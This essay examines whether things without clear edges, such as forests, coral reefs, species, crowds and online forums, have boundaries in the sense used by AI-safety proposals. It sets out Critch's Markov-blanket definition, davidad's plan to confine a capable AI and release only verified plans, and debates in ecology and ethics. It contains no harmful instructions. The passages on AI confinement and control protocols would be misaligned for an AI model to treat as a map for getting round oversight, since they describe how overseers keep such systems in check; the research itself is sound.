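# Ecosystems, species, crowds and online communities: do things without clear edges have boundaries an AI should respect?

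## What respecting a boundary means, and the cases it leaves open

AI alignment is the branch of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems act as people would want them to. Most work in the field starts from human preferences, working out what people want so that an AI can act on it. A smaller line of work, which took shape on the research forum LessWrong from 2022 onwards, starts from boundaries, such as a cell's membrane or a person's skin. The idea is that an AI that never forces its way through boundaries would already be a good part of the way to being safe. This is harder to apply to living things and groups that have no clear edge. If an AI wrecked a forest, a species or an online community, it is far from obvious which boundary it would have crossed.

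### Why start from boundaries

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists difficulties that even defenders of the preference approach admit: someone has to combine the conflicting wishes of many people, some wishes are antisocial, wishes change, and it is hard to infer them from behaviour. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, responded by aiming "to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences", as quoted in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024). On this approach, an AI has to leave a bacterium's membrane intact to respect it, but doesn't have to find out what, if anything, the bacterium wants.

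Nobody can ask a forest for its preferences, so a rule about respecting preferences protects a forest only as far as people care about it. A rule about respecting boundaries might protect the forest directly, provided the forest has a boundary.

Critch's examples of boundaries go well beyond organisms. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) reproduces his list: a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a local computer network, a lasting separation between two social groups, and a national border. He cautions that he doesn't mean just any constraint or social norm. Each example separates, at least roughly, cause and effect on one side from cause and effect on the other.

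### The definition

The formal version is in Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). He divides the state of the whole world, at each moment, into four parts:

- the inside, which he calls the viscera (*V*);
- the active boundary (*A*), meaning those features of the boundary that the inside mainly controls, roughly its actions;
- the passive boundary (*P*), meaning those features that the surroundings mainly control, roughly its perceptions;
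- the environment (*E*), which is everything else.

Light in a room reaches a person's brain through the eyes, which belong to *P*. The person's thoughts affect the room through speech and movement, which belong to *A*. No arrow runs directly between the room and the brain.

Statisticians call a go-between of this kind a Markov blanket. It is a set of variables whose values, once known, make the inside and the outside independent, so learning more about the outside gives you no further information about the inside. Researchers working on the free energy principle, a theory of living systems that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, had already sorted blanket variables into "sensory" and "active" ones, as Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) describe. Critch noticed the similarity late in his drafting and found it encouraging, although he rejects that literature's assumption that organisms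 minimise surprise.

No real separation is perfect, so Critch measures how far it fails, in each direction:

$$\text{Infil}(\phi)=\text{Agg}_{t\ge 0}\; I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t \,\big|\, V_t,A_t,P_t\big)$$

$$\text{Exfil}(\phi)=\text{Agg}_{t\ge 0}\; I\big((P_{t+1},E_{t+1});\,V_t \,\big|\, A_t,P_t,E_t\big)$$

*I* stands for conditional mutual information, the number of bits that one variable adds to your knowledge of another when you already know whatever stands after the bar. *Agg* is a way of combining results over time, such as an average or a maximum, and φ is a probability distribution over possible histories of the world. Infiltration is how much the present environment adds to a forecast of the inside and its next action when you already know the inside and the boundary. Exfiltration is the same measure for information flowing outwards. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*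 (2023), a plainer retelling of Critch's post, defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket and treats exfiltration as a loss of privacy, something like mind-reading.

The boundary is perfect when both quantities are zero. Critch calls the realistic case an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is approximate because it leaks a little, and directed because the inward and outward channels are distinct.

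### A boundary made of three bits

A toy case illustrates the leakage number. An outside bit is 0 or 1 with equal chance. A boundary bit copies it, with an error 20% of the time, and an inside bit copies the boundary bit. There are no actions and only one round of copying, so the only leakage to measure runs inwards.

If the boundary bit is 1, the inside bit is also 1, and learning the outside bit adds no information about it, so leakage is zero. The inside bit still matches the outside bit 80% of the time, so the outside has plenty of influence on the inside, all of it through the boundary.

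Now suppose the inside bit bypasses the boundary and copies the outside bit directly 10% of the time. When the boundary is 1, the inside bit can be 0 only if the boundary made an error (20%) and the inside bit took the direct route (10%), which happens 2% of the time. A 2% chance carries 0.1414 bits of uncertainty. If we also know the outside bit, the inside bit is certain in the 80% of cases where the outside bit agrees with the boundary. In the other 20%, the inside bit matches the outside bit one time in ten, which leaves 0.4690 bits of uncertainty. The average is 0.2 × 0.4690, or 0.0938 bits. Knowing the outside bit therefore removes 0.1414 − 0.0938 = 0.0476 bits of uncertainty about the inside bit, and this is the leakage.

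For a direct-copying rate *q*, the general formula is *h*(0.2*q*) − 0.2*h*(*q*), where *h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

| Inside bit copies the outside directly | Inside bit differs from the boundary bit | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| never | never | 0 bits |
| 10% of the time | 2% of the time | about 0.048 bits |
| 50% of the time | 10% of the time | about 0.27 bits |
| always | 20% of the time | about 0.72 bits |

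In the bottom row, the boundary bit plays no part. Somewhere between the top row and the bottom it stops counting as a boundary, and the arithmetic doesn't determine where. Having a boundary is a matter of degree, so someone would have to choose a cut-off for an AI told to respect boundaries.

The number is also more sensitive to assumptions than it looks. If the boundary bit copied without any errors, anyone who knew the boundary would already know the outside, so leakage would be zero in every row, even the last, despite the bypass. More generally, the result depends on φ, which represents the histories of the world the analyst thinks likely.

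People's boundaries are vague too, though those of forests may well be vaguer. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* mentions the viruses a person breathes in and the faint brain waves that spread out from the head. How complete a person's boundaries are can also change over a lifetime. One commenter under Critch's post asked when exactly a baby, which begins inside its mother, gains full boundaries, and what happens to the boundaries of someone who loses their faculties over years of dying.

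### What a cell has besides low leakage

Low leakage alone is easy to achieve. If the outermost layer of water in a cubic metre of open sea counts as its boundary, then over a short enough moment almost nothing will get from the outside to the middle except through that layer. Nobody thinks an AI should respect the cube, so Critch's definition also requires that the boundary and the inside together carry out a decision-making process that keeps both going.

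A living cell is the standard illustration. Its membrane is a thin double layer of fatty molecules that wear out, and enzymes inside the cell make new ones. A system that continually produces and repairs its own parts in this way is self-maintaining. The cell also has closure, meaning that the processes that keep it alive depend on each other in a loop. The enzymes build the membrane, which holds them together at a useful concentration and has pores and pumps that admit the raw materials for making more enzymes. If any of these is lost, the rest soon stop. Every cell still needs food or light from elsewhere, but the machinery that turns food into new cell parts is itself part of the cell.

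The cell's boundary is thus more like an ongoing activity than a wall. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022) argues that the constant destruction and renewal of boundaries is what distinguishes living systems, and concludes that stable Markov blankets are not features of organisms. This is one position in a wider dispute over whether such blankets are real edges or products of a model.

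A living thing can also open its boundary. Critch imagines two paramecia, which are single-celled pond creatures, each letting the other in to exchange DNA. This crosses their boundaries without violating them, because it happens in accordance with each one's own way of deciding. Similarly, surgery doesn't violate a patient's boundary if the patient consents to it. An AI following a boundary rule with no exception for consent would stop the surgeon. But that exception can apply only to things that can consent, and a reef has no evident way to do so.

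### Five things that lack part of this

Set beside a cell, five familiar cases each come up short, in different places.

A forest maintains itself fairly well. Leaves fall and rot into soil, the soil feeds the trees, and the trees keep the ground shaded and damp enough for many of their seedlings. But it has no membrane. Seeds, birds, smoke and rain come in from every direction with little to filter them, and at the edge the trees often thin out into scrub.

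A coral reef builds and repairs its own structure, as corals lay down limestone skeletons and new coral grows over damage. A diver can often see where the rock stops, but no surface filters what enters the reef. Seawater washes through it, carrying food and the drifting larvae of corals from other reefs. Because part of the reef's next generation may come from those larvae, its closure is incomplete.

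The gap is more basic with a species, because a species has no inside. Tigers in Sumatra and tigers in India share ancestors, but no day-to-day process joins their bodies into one system, and no surface could enclose all tigers and nothing else. Whatever stops tigers from breeding with leopards is in the individual animals.

A crowd at a football match has a location and, for a couple of hours, an approximate edge, but it doesn't maintain itself. Nobody replaces the people who leave, and the crowd is gone soon after the final whistle.

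An online forum may have the best membrane of the five, because people register, moderators delete posts and ban troublemakers, and the members often write the rules. But it lacks closure. A company that owns the servers can switch them off, and the members eat, sleep and form most of their opinions elsewhere. A public forum also has a lot of exfiltration by design, since anyone can read it.

### Clean water and clean air

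David Dalrymple, who goes by davidad, did the most to turn boundaries into a practical safety plan. He directed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. His plan, the Open Agency Architecture, was to confine a very capable AI and release only those of its plans that provably met certain safety conditions, including that they violated no human's boundaries. He expected gaps from the beginning. In remarks collected in the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, he noted that such conditions would cover violence and pandemics but probably not cancer, which happens inside a person's boundary. In a February 2023 tweet, reproduced in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023), he imagined a "night watchman" AI that would perhaps only defend boundaries, including those of aggressors.

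In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a written dialogue from February 2024, the interviewer suggested that davidad meant the boundaries of moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake. These would be humans above all, to some degree plants and animals, and maybe nations and institutions. Davidad agreed, "to first order". He wrote that his ultimate goal was to formalise prohibitions on doing harm, on disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, on shutting humans out of cooperation. The interviewer also proposed that boundaries would not be enough for safety, and that someone would probably have to specify clean water, clean air and a small set of other things separately. Davidad agreed without elaborating.

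He had explained why a few days earlier, in the comments under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. A reader asked whether destroying all of someone's food sources without touching their body would pierce their membrane. "Almost surely not," davidad answered, and he concluded that a safety plan would also need a handful of positive goals, such as clean water, sustenance and a hospitable atmosphere. Pouring concrete around an occupied house probably would count. The difference comes from his test, under which an AI pierces a boundary when it causes the simplified causal model of the thing inside to predict worse than before. The usual model of a person includes being able to walk out into the street, and the concrete makes that false.

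Under this test, a forest with no edge on the map might still have a boundary in a good enough causal model, because Davidad insists that boundaries divide up a causal model and not physical space. But the reply about food leaves the forest with much less protection. If cutting off a person's food crosses no boundary, it is hard to see why an AI would cross one by diverting the river upstream of a forest, which cuts off the forest's water without touching a tree.

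Why not push the boundary outwards until it takes in the food and the river? Another commenter on the same post foresaw the move and thought it fatal. Draw a membrane tightly, the argument goes, and there will be easy ways to destroy what is inside without piercing it. Draw it widely enough to prevent that, and everybody's membranes overlap, people pierce each other's all day, and the real work falls to some unstated theory of who has consented to what. The commenter offered this as a suspicion and gave no proof, and another reader objected on exactly that point. For shared things like rivers and air, though, the suspicion looks right. A person, a farm and a forest can all depend on one river, and a membrane around each that included the river would give each of them a veto over the others. (A further commenter suggested that communities might get their boundaries from custom and local law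 instead.)

Later proposals also leave these cases open. Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025), which he developed independently of davidad, describes a superhuman AI with the narrow job of keeping the peace. It would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism, dangerous rival AIs and premature claims to outer space. The listed duties do not include protecting air, water or other species.

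Davidad has moved away from the approach. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that his programme would broaden its mathematical toolkit and stop investing in specialised AI systems to use it. In *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), a dialogue with Gabriel Alfour, he argued that the leading language models had grasped what it means to be good, and that this is more than a reflection of human values. Alfour answered that neither humans nor models have discovered any such concept. By July 2026, when The Cognitive Revolution interviewed him for the episode *Alignment with Awakening*, he had left ARIA and thought the premise of his old plan, that the world would coordinate to make everyone use AI safely, no longer held. The episode's long list of topics does not include boundaries.

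In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (January 2026), Vals and davidad discussed which principles independent minds would come to share. Davidad expected them to agree on non-coercion, but he did not expect them all to agree on one vote per human, because of "the difficulty of identifying individuals in general". Non-coercion is close in spirit to respect for boundaries, and it raises the same difficulty for forests and crowds, because an AI has to know what counts as one thing before it can refrain from coercing it.

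People hold four competing views on what an AI should do about things without clear edges. On the first, ecological communities are individuals with their own limits, which an AI should respect as it would an organism's. On the second, only the members count, so harm to a forest or a crowd is just harm to the trees, animals or people in it. On the third, these things have no natural boundaries, and people must draw them through law, custom or agreement. On the fourth, instead of respecting boundaries in these cases, an AI should keep conditions such as water quality and sea temperature on the safe side of thresholds beyond which serious damage is likely.

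## The view that ecological communities are individuals

Biologists call the populations of different species living in one place an ecological community. On this view, a community such as a forest or a prairie is a single individual, much as a dog is, and an AI could harm the community itself, beyond any harm to the plants and animals in it. The first scientists to hold this view compared communities to organisms. Most of its defenders today no longer make that comparison but still think communities are individuals.

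### Clements and the complex organism

Botanists around 1900 sorted vegetation largely by how it looked, and they could not agree on what words like "formation" and "association" referred to (Eliot 2011, *The Legend of Order and Chaos*). To resolve this confusion, Frederic Clements (1874–1945), a botanist from Nebraska, proposed sorting vegetation by its causes. A botanist would measure the water, light, temperature and soil of a place with instruments, and a plant formation would end where the conditions that produced it ended. Several leading colleagues thought this was a clear scientific advance.

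Clements also had a theory of how vegetation develops, a process ecologists call succession. It starts with bare ground, left perhaps by a landslide. Seeds and spores arrive, and some germinate, grow and reproduce. The plants compete and alter the place they live in. On bare rock, lichens and mosses trap dust and make a little soil, grasses take root and deepen it, and shrubs move in and shade out the grasses. Each set of plants makes the ground more suitable for the plants that replace it. This continues until the plants growing there can reproduce in the conditions they have created. After that, only the climate limits what grows there. Clements called this end state the climax, and he thought each climate had its own, such as grassland on the dry plains and broadleaved forest further east.

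*Clements e o conceito de clímax* (Martins and Martins, 2020) traces the idea of the climax through Clements's writings. The word "climax" is absent from his works of 1904 and 1905 but appears in *Plant Succession* (1916). By his long essay of 1936, the concept had gained detail but barely changed. In the 1916 book, Clements compared succession to the growth of an animal or plant: "The climax formation is the adult organism, the fully developed community". The earlier stages were its youth. After fire destroyed a mature forest, much the same stages would follow in much the same order, which he counted as the forest reproducing itself. He called the whole a "complex organism".

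The comparison is attractive because a burnt forest often does grow back through recognisable stages, whereas a heap of stones has no typical course of development, no mature form and no way of recovering from damage. If Clements was right, it would also be fairly easy to define harm to a community as whatever sets it back from its adult form or stops it reaching that form.

The philosopher Thomas Kirchhoff argued in 2020 that by "complex organism" Clements meant a community controlled by its dominant species, and not, as people usually assume, one in which every species serves the others as the heart serves the lungs. Climate determines which plants can dominate, and the dominant plants determine what can live among them. Beech trees cast deep shade, for example, so only plants that tolerate shade grow on the floor of a beech wood. The flowers there depend on the beeches, but the beeches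 would do well enough without them. Felling the beeches would destroy the community, while losing one kind of flower might hardly affect it. If Kirchhoff is right, Clements offers little support for the idea that each species in a community is indispensable to the rest.

Eliot likewise thinks that later writers made Clements out to be an extremist who saw sharp edges everywhere. Clements partly invited this by inventing names for so many kinds of vegetation patch (associations, consociations, faciations, lociations, societies and clans). But two of his early admirers, the British botanists Blackman and Tansley, granted in 1905 that one formation often shades into the next. They said that species do the same, and still believed that both formations and species were real.

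Clements's theory began to lose favour in the 1930s. Henry Gleason had argued since 1917 that plant species disperse and settle independently of one another. Then, during the Dust Bowl, drought and wind stripped soil from the newly ploughed Great Plains, and disturbance began to look more normal than orderly development. Eliot infers that the theory did not fade purely because it was wrong. That seems fair, although the Dust Bowl was also some evidence against the theory, since a community can develop slowly towards a stable climax only if its habitat remains stable for long enough.

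*The Chicago school of ecology's evolutionary superorganism and the clements-wright connection* (Huneman, 2025) traces how animal ecologists took up the idea that a community is an organism. Clements and the zoologist Victor Shelford extended the original scheme to animals in *Bioecology* (1939). Ten years later, a group around the University of Chicago published *Principles of Animal Ecology*, which kept the idea but based it on evolution rather than on physiology and development, as Clements had. The group drew on the geneticist Sewall Wright as well as on Clements, and worked out a systematic correspondence between cells, organisms and communities. By focusing on populations, they could apply Darwin's ideas to whole communities.

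The synthesis collapsed within about a decade. Huneman attributes this to the rise of density-dependent accounts of population size, in which crowding slows a population's growth, for instance because food runs short. If crowding can explain why populations stay steady, ecologists have less need to suppose that a community regulates its members as a body regulates its cells.

### Individuals without organisms

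Many evolutionary biologists count something as an individual only if natural selection acts on it as a unit. Single animals meet this test, and some colonies of ants or bees probably do too. Ecological communities are much weaker candidates, because they would need something like offspring communities that resemble them, and good evidence of selection among whole communities outside the laboratory is hard to find.

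Modern defenders therefore use a weaker test. Huneman (2014), in *Individuality as a Theoretical Scheme. II*, proposed that in any field we use what we know about interactions to pick out individuals. He built on Herbert Simon's idea of quasi-independence, in which the parts of a subsystem interact more strongly with each other than with anything outside it. The philosopher Jay Odenbaugh had defended the reality of communities along similar lines in 2007. He found a middle position in the work of the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson, on which the species in a community need not be as tightly integrated as they are in the usual reading of Clements, but must do more than happen to live side by side.

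Millstein (2016), in *Is Aldo Leopold's ‘Land Community’ an Individual?*, addresses J. Baird Callicott's worry that the boundaries of ecosystems are difficult to identify. (An ecosystem is a community together with its physical surroundings and the flows of matter and energy between them.) She also uses interactions to locate boundaries, placing an ecosystem's edge where the interactions become markedly weaker.

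A simple version of the test can be written in one line. Let *S* be a set of species, let *a<sub>ij</sub>* be the strength of the interaction between species *i* and species *j*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *H* be the cut-off above which an interaction counts as strong. Then *S* qualifies if

$$\text{for every } i \in S:\quad \{\,j : a_{ij} \ge H\,\} \subseteq S$$

The condition is that no member of *S* interacts strongly with anything outside *S*. Two separate clusters combined would also meet it, so the individuals are the smallest sets that meet it. Huneman's fuller version replaces each fixed interaction strength with the probability that the interaction is strong, so it needs a second cut-off for how high that probability must be.

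### Five species and a cut-off

For example, water fleas and minnows live in a pond, voles and grass live in the meadow beside it, and a heron hunts in both. The strengths below are invented.

| | Water fleas | Minnows | Heron | Voles | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Water fleas** | – | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Minnows** | 0.9 | – | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Heron** | 0.1 | 0.6 | – | 0.3 | 0 |
| **Voles** | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | – | 0.8 |
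| **Grass** | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | – |

If the cut-off is 0.5, a cluster that starts with the water fleas adds the minnows, their only strong partner, and then the heron, which is strongly linked to the minnows. The cluster stops there because the heron's link to the voles is only 0.3. The voles and the grass form a second cluster, so the boundary runs between the heron and the voles.

Averages also place the heron with the pond. Its average interaction is (0.1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.35 with the two pond species and (0.3 + 0)/2 = 0.15 with the two meadow species. The margin is smaller than the minnows' (0.75 against 0).

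Now move the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Strong links | Individuals found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | fleas–minnows, minnows–heron, heron–voles, voles–grass | one, containing all five species |
| 0.5 | fleas–minnows, minnows–heron, voles–grass | pond with heron; meadow |
| 0.7 | fleas–minnows, voles–grass | pond; meadow; heron on its own |
| 0.95 | none | five separate species |

The clusters are nested, which suits ecology, where gut bacteria live inside a monkey that lives in a forest. But the number of individuals depends on where somebody sets the cut-off. One option is to base the cut-off on the system itself, for instance on its average. The average over the ten pairs here is 0.28, and the heron–vole link is just above that, so all five species count as one individual, though they would count as two if the heron ate slightly fewer voles.

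The edge can also move with the seasons. Suppose the pond freezes and the heron hunts more voles, so that its link to the minnows falls to 0.3 and its link to the voles rises to 0.6. At a cut-off of 0.5, the heron now belongs to the meadow.

Defenders can accept all this and still deny that the clusters are arbitrary. The minnows and the grass don't form a cluster by themselves at any cut-off. The philosopher Kim Sterelny distinguishes "indexical" from "ontological" communities. An ecologist who studies herons might list everything that herons interact with and call that the heron's community, but it would be an indexical one, since the list would exist only because of the ecologist's interest. In the worked example, once someone has chosen what to measure and how strong an interaction must be to count, the species' interactions determine the clusters. Real networks seem to differ in how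 far they cluster. Fontaine and colleagues concluded in 2011, on evidence they called scarce, that intimate relationships, such as those between birds and their parasites, tend to form separate compartments, while looser ones, such as those between plants and pollinators, tend not to.

This kind of edge is a gap in a web of causes and need not be a line on the ground, so it fits davidad's causal notion of a boundary. It is less like a membrane, because the test doesn't require the cluster to build its edge, repair it or filter what comes in.

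A bigger difficulty is that the test measures only how strong an interaction is, not whether it does any good. An ash wood and the fungus killing it interact very strongly, so they would belong to the same cluster. An AI told to respect that individual as it is would have to leave the fungus alone.

### From individuality to protection

Being an individual can't be enough to deserve protection, because a pebble is an individual and nobody owes it anything. In an earlier talk with the same title as her paper, Millstein (2015) said that it might seem a community has to be an individual to have value in its own right, but that this would not be enough.

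To show why preserving a community might depend on what communities are like, Eliot suggests imagining an attempt to preserve a litre of sea where it is. If you follow the water molecules, they scatter, and if you watch the place, different molecules keep arriving, so there is nothing to preserve. He accepts that people can preserve communities only if communities are real and have some order, but he denies that this requires Clements to have been right. Allan Fitzsimmons argued in 1999 that ecosystem boundaries are guesswork and that conservation policy therefore protects illusions. If Eliot is right, that conclusion doesn't follow from the failure of the organism theory, because the pond and the meadow could be real clusters without being organisms.

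The positive case for protection mostly goes back to Aldo Leopold (1887–1948), an American forester and wildlife manager. In *A Sand County Almanac*, which appeared the year after his death, he called for a "land ethic" that would extend moral concern to the whole community of people, animals, plants, soils and waters. Millstein (2024), in *The Land Is Our Community*, reconstructs his argument like this:

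1. We accept ethical limits on how we treat other people and society because we and they are interdependent.
2. We are also interdependent with other species, soils and waters.
3. So we ought to accept ethical limits on how we treat the land community too.

Ecology supports the second premise reasonably well. The argument depends on the first, specifically its claim that interdependence is why we have duties. Most people think they have duties to strangers on whom they will never depend, and to people not yet born, who can do nothing for them. These duties give no reason to extend ethics to soil if something other than interdependence explains them, such as people's capacity to suffer. A defender can reply that ethics began with interdependence, which is plausible, but how people came to accept duties doesn't by itself show what the duties are. The argument doesn't require the community to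 be an individual, only that we belong to it. Millstein reads Leopold as valuing both the community and its individual members.

Callicott, Leopold's best-known philosophical defender, follows Hume and Darwin in holding that moral sentiments evolved because they held groups together, and that we feel them toward whomever we recognise as belonging to our group. We learn from ecology that we are members of a biotic community, so the same sentiments should come to cover it. This argument depends on the premise that our obligations are based on such sentiments, once they are well informed. That makes it hard to show that someone who learns all the ecology and still feels nothing for a bog has any obligation to it.

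Callicott considered the heart of the land ethic to be Leopold's maxim that an act should be judged by whether it helps to keep a biotic community whole, stable and beautiful. By 1996 the word "stability" worried him, because he saw traces of Clements's superorganism in Leopold and ecologists had come to regard fire, flood and disease as normal. He revised the maxim to condemn disturbance outside the normal scales of space and time. Under this version, a hillside fire started by lightning is acceptable, but clearing a region the size of a country within a few decades is not. An AI could largely follow the revised maxim without finding the community's edge, because it would mostly need to know how large and how fast disturbances there usually are.

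The American philosopher Holmes Rolston III defended the value of ecosystems by pointing to what they produce. He conceded that an ecosystem has no brain, genome or skin, but thought critics who demanded these were wrongly looking for the features of an organism at the level of the ecosystem. In his view, an organism defends its own life and kind, while an ecosystem produces new kinds over evolutionary time and fits them to one another, partly through its loose organization. If organisms have value in themselves, Rolston thought, it would be odd to value them but treat the process that creates them as only a tool. He called the value of that process systemic.

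Rolston's argument depends on the premise that whatever reliably produces valuable things is valuable in its own right, which is doubtful as a general rule. Wars have produced great poetry and useful medicine, but few people value war for its own sake for that reason. Rolston could answer that the poetry was a by-product, whereas producing life is most of what an ecosystem does. But ecosystems also produce parasites, famine and many animals that die within days of birth, and someone who cares about those animals may judge the process by what happens to them.

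## The view that only the members count

When someone clears a wood, many oaks, beetles and birds die. On the individualist view, those deaths and the losses to people who used or loved the wood are all there is to count, and the wood itself is not a further victim. The view combines the ecological claim that a community is just the organisms that happen to live in one place with the moral claim that you can only wrong a thing that has interests. Someone could accept the moral claim even if communities turned out to be tightly organised.

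### Gleason's coincidence

The ecological claim goes back to the botanist Henry Gleason, who rejected Clements's comparison of a community to an organism. In *The Individualistic Concept of the Plant Association* (1926), Gleason argued from the way any familiar plant spreads. Most of its seeds land close by, while a few travel far. A seed germinates if it gets the right light, moisture, oxygen and warmth, even between folds of paper. It doesn't respond to neighbouring plants as such, though they may supply or spoil those conditions.

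If every species in a region does this for long enough, each patch of ground comes to hold the species that can reach it and tolerate its conditions. Two woods look alike because they have similar soil and climate and receive seeds from the same surrounding plants. Gleason asked whether an association, the botanists' word for a recognisable area of vegetation, was therefore "merely a coincidence". He meant that two causes, the arrival of seeds and their selection by the environment, happen to coincide over an area, not that anything can grow anywhere.

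Gleason reported that on the Mississippi's floodplain in Minnesota, one mile of forest looks just like the next. Several hundred miles downstream the plants are almost completely different, yet a botanist could not sensibly mark a boundary anywhere along the way. Gleason also imagined identical ponds dug in farmland, far from any marsh, though an imagined case proves little by itself. Wind would bring cattails to some ponds and birds would bring other water plants to others, so within three or four years each pond would look different, even though conditions in all of them began the same. He thought it an academic question whether the ponds held one association or several.

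He conceded that "plant associations exist" and that a single step can take you from one into another where the environment changes abruptly. He also accepted that plants affect each other. Thick growth on a dune alters the light and moisture, and when loggers fell a forest of beech and maple, most of the herbs underneath die of exposure to sun and wind. His definition covers plants growing side by side "either with or without mutual influence". But he denied that such influence turns the plants into a unit. A woodland herb needs shade, but any tree that casts the right shade can provide it.

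### Goals and by-products

Even if Gleason was wrong and forests are well organised, an individualist can still deny that anyone can wrong a forest. The American philosopher Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, asked why a dog could have rights when the Taj Mahal could not, although both need looking after. A trustee who manages money left to a dog acts for the dog's sake, whereas the Taj Mahal's custodians act for the sake of the people who value it. The building has no desires, so nothing can be good or bad for it. Feinberg concluded that only beings with interests can have rights. He thought interests grow out of desires, and desires require at least rudimentary beliefs. Trees fail this test, and so do species: "Individual elephants can have interests, but the species elephant cannot."

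Many environmental philosophers find the test too strict. An oak's roots grow towards water and its leaves towards light, and drought seems bad for the oak whether or not anyone cares. But if having goals is enough to have interests, even without a mind, a forest might have interests too, since it seems to aim at recovering from fire and holding on to its soil.

The philosopher Harley Cahen replied in 1988 that goals can give rise to interests but by-products can't. A heart pumps blood and also thumps, but animals have hearts because pumping kept their ancestors alive, so the thumping is a by-product. After a fire, each seedling grows towards the light as its ancestors did, and the forest's recovery is the combined result. Recovery would be a goal of the forest itself only if selection had favoured forests that recovered over forests that didn't, and evidence of selection among whole communities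 is scarce. The recovery is therefore a by-product too, and the forest has no interest in it.

Rolston, who defended the value of ecosystems, put his opponents' case this way: "From the skin out, everything is different." Outside the individual organism, young pines smother each other, black walnuts poison their neighbours, and the chokecherry's fruit lures birds.

Defenders of ecosystem interests have criticized the claim that interests depend on past selection. Biologists use "unit of selection" for several different things, and on one reading only genes qualify, so genes would have interests and dogs would not. Past selection can also be a poor guide to what is good for an animal now. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest horizon, which used to lead them to the sea but now sometimes leads them to a lit hotel. And if a laboratory built an organism identical to a wild one,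 it would be odd to deny that it had interests just because it had no ancestors. These objections seriously weaken the selection test, but even refuting it wouldn't show that anything is good for a forest.

Another reply is that organisms are rather like ecosystems. A human body contains roughly as many bacterial cells as human ones, and the bacteria help with digestion and immunity. So something made up of many species can still have interests. That is true, but a person also has desires, which were Feinberg's only requirement for having interests.

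A more promising reply is that a system's interests depend on how it regulates itself now, whatever its history. An article from BBVA OpenMind collects similar claims, including Rolston's statement that homeostasis, the holding of conditions steady, is the "paramount law" of ecological theory. But a thermostat also holds conditions steady. *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, by Moosavi, discusses this objection, which philosophers sometimes call the Problem of Scope. If being organised to perform functions is enough for having interests, then machines have interests. The problem arises even for individual plants. A defender has to find something that an oak and a forest share and a thermostat lacks. Self-maintenance is the obvious candidate, since no thermostat builds itself, but ecologists would have to determine how far ecosystems maintain themselves.

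Cahen's argument therefore still works against anyone who infers that a forest has interests just because it seems to have goals, but it is much weaker against someone who thinks a forest can be valuable without anything being good *for* it.

### Preserving what has no edge

Some opponents of ecosystem protection base their case on ecosystems' unclear edges, not on whether ecosystems have interests. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, published a commentary against the US government's plans to manage land by ecosystem. It pointed out that any piece of land lies in countless ecosystems at once, that their boundaries move, and that there is no rule for choosing the best map. The institute was mainly worried that officials could use such a vague idea to regulate anyone's property. A related Cato Institute paper granted that the concept is useful in science and objected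 only to using it as a geographic guide for policy.

Allan Fitzsimmons made the case at book length in *Defending Illusions*. Mark Sagoff's favourable review, Issues in Science and Technology's *The Ecosystem Illusion* (2000), brings out its central step:

1. To say that people have preserved or destroyed an ecosystem, you need to be able to tell whether the same ecosystem is still there.
2. Ecosystems change all the time, and ecologists have no agreed way of identifying the same one through the changes.
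3. So nobody has a basis for saying that an ecosystem has survived or perished.

If a lake silts up and becomes a marsh, did one ecosystem adapt, or did it die and another replace it? On this argument, the answer depends entirely on the observer. Fitzsimmons doesn't object to protecting wetlands or endangered species, where the aim is clear enough for people to measure progress.

Eliot accepts that if communities were like his litre of sea, it would make no sense to preserve them. But he thinks the comparison appeals to people because of caricatures of Clements and Gleason. The caricatured Clements believed that communities were superorganisms with sharp edges, and the caricatured Gleason believed that they were unrelated plants thrown together by chance. If those were the only choices, refuting Clements would leave no community to protect.

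Neither Gleason nor Clements fits the view usually attributed to him. In 1936 Gleason wrote that a large plant shades a smaller one and drops leaves on its soil, while the smaller one catches rain and shades the large one's seedlings. He thought the combined effect of all the plants probably did much to keep an association uniform, and he called a stand of vegetation "a concrete entity". Clements thought plants influence each other only through things like light, water and soil, so one species could replace another that had the same effects. He was also willing to restore highway verges, whose edges no natural process had set. Eliot compares the pair to two people who watch a sandcastle wash away and agree about every gust and wave but form different general theories of how sandcastles disappear.

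Eliot thinks conservationists can preserve the dependences between species. For example, keeping the plants that arrive late in a succession usually means keeping the whole succession going. Removing the wolves from an area can change which other species live there. Species that depend on each other like this differ from a litre of seawater, even if nobody can say exactly where the group ends.

This seems enough to defeat the general claim that conservation protects illusions. Gleason's ponds also count against it, although he didn't use them for this purpose. Each pond has a bank that anyone can find, even though its plants got there by accident, so a group that formed by chance can still have a clear edge. The complaint about maps still holds, however, because somebody has to decide which dependences matter and how much change is too much. Eliot himself thinks that the right criteria for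 a community depend on what people want the concept for.

### A hundred untouched plants

In January 2023 davidad said his favourite target for an AI was to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", a remark reproduced in the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*. This is close to pure individualism. A forest is not a sentient being, plants probably aren't either, and a seedling that hasn't sprouted doesn't exist yet. The rule would stop an AI from shooting an owl, but not obviously from felling the wood where the owl hunts, provided it had time to fly off.

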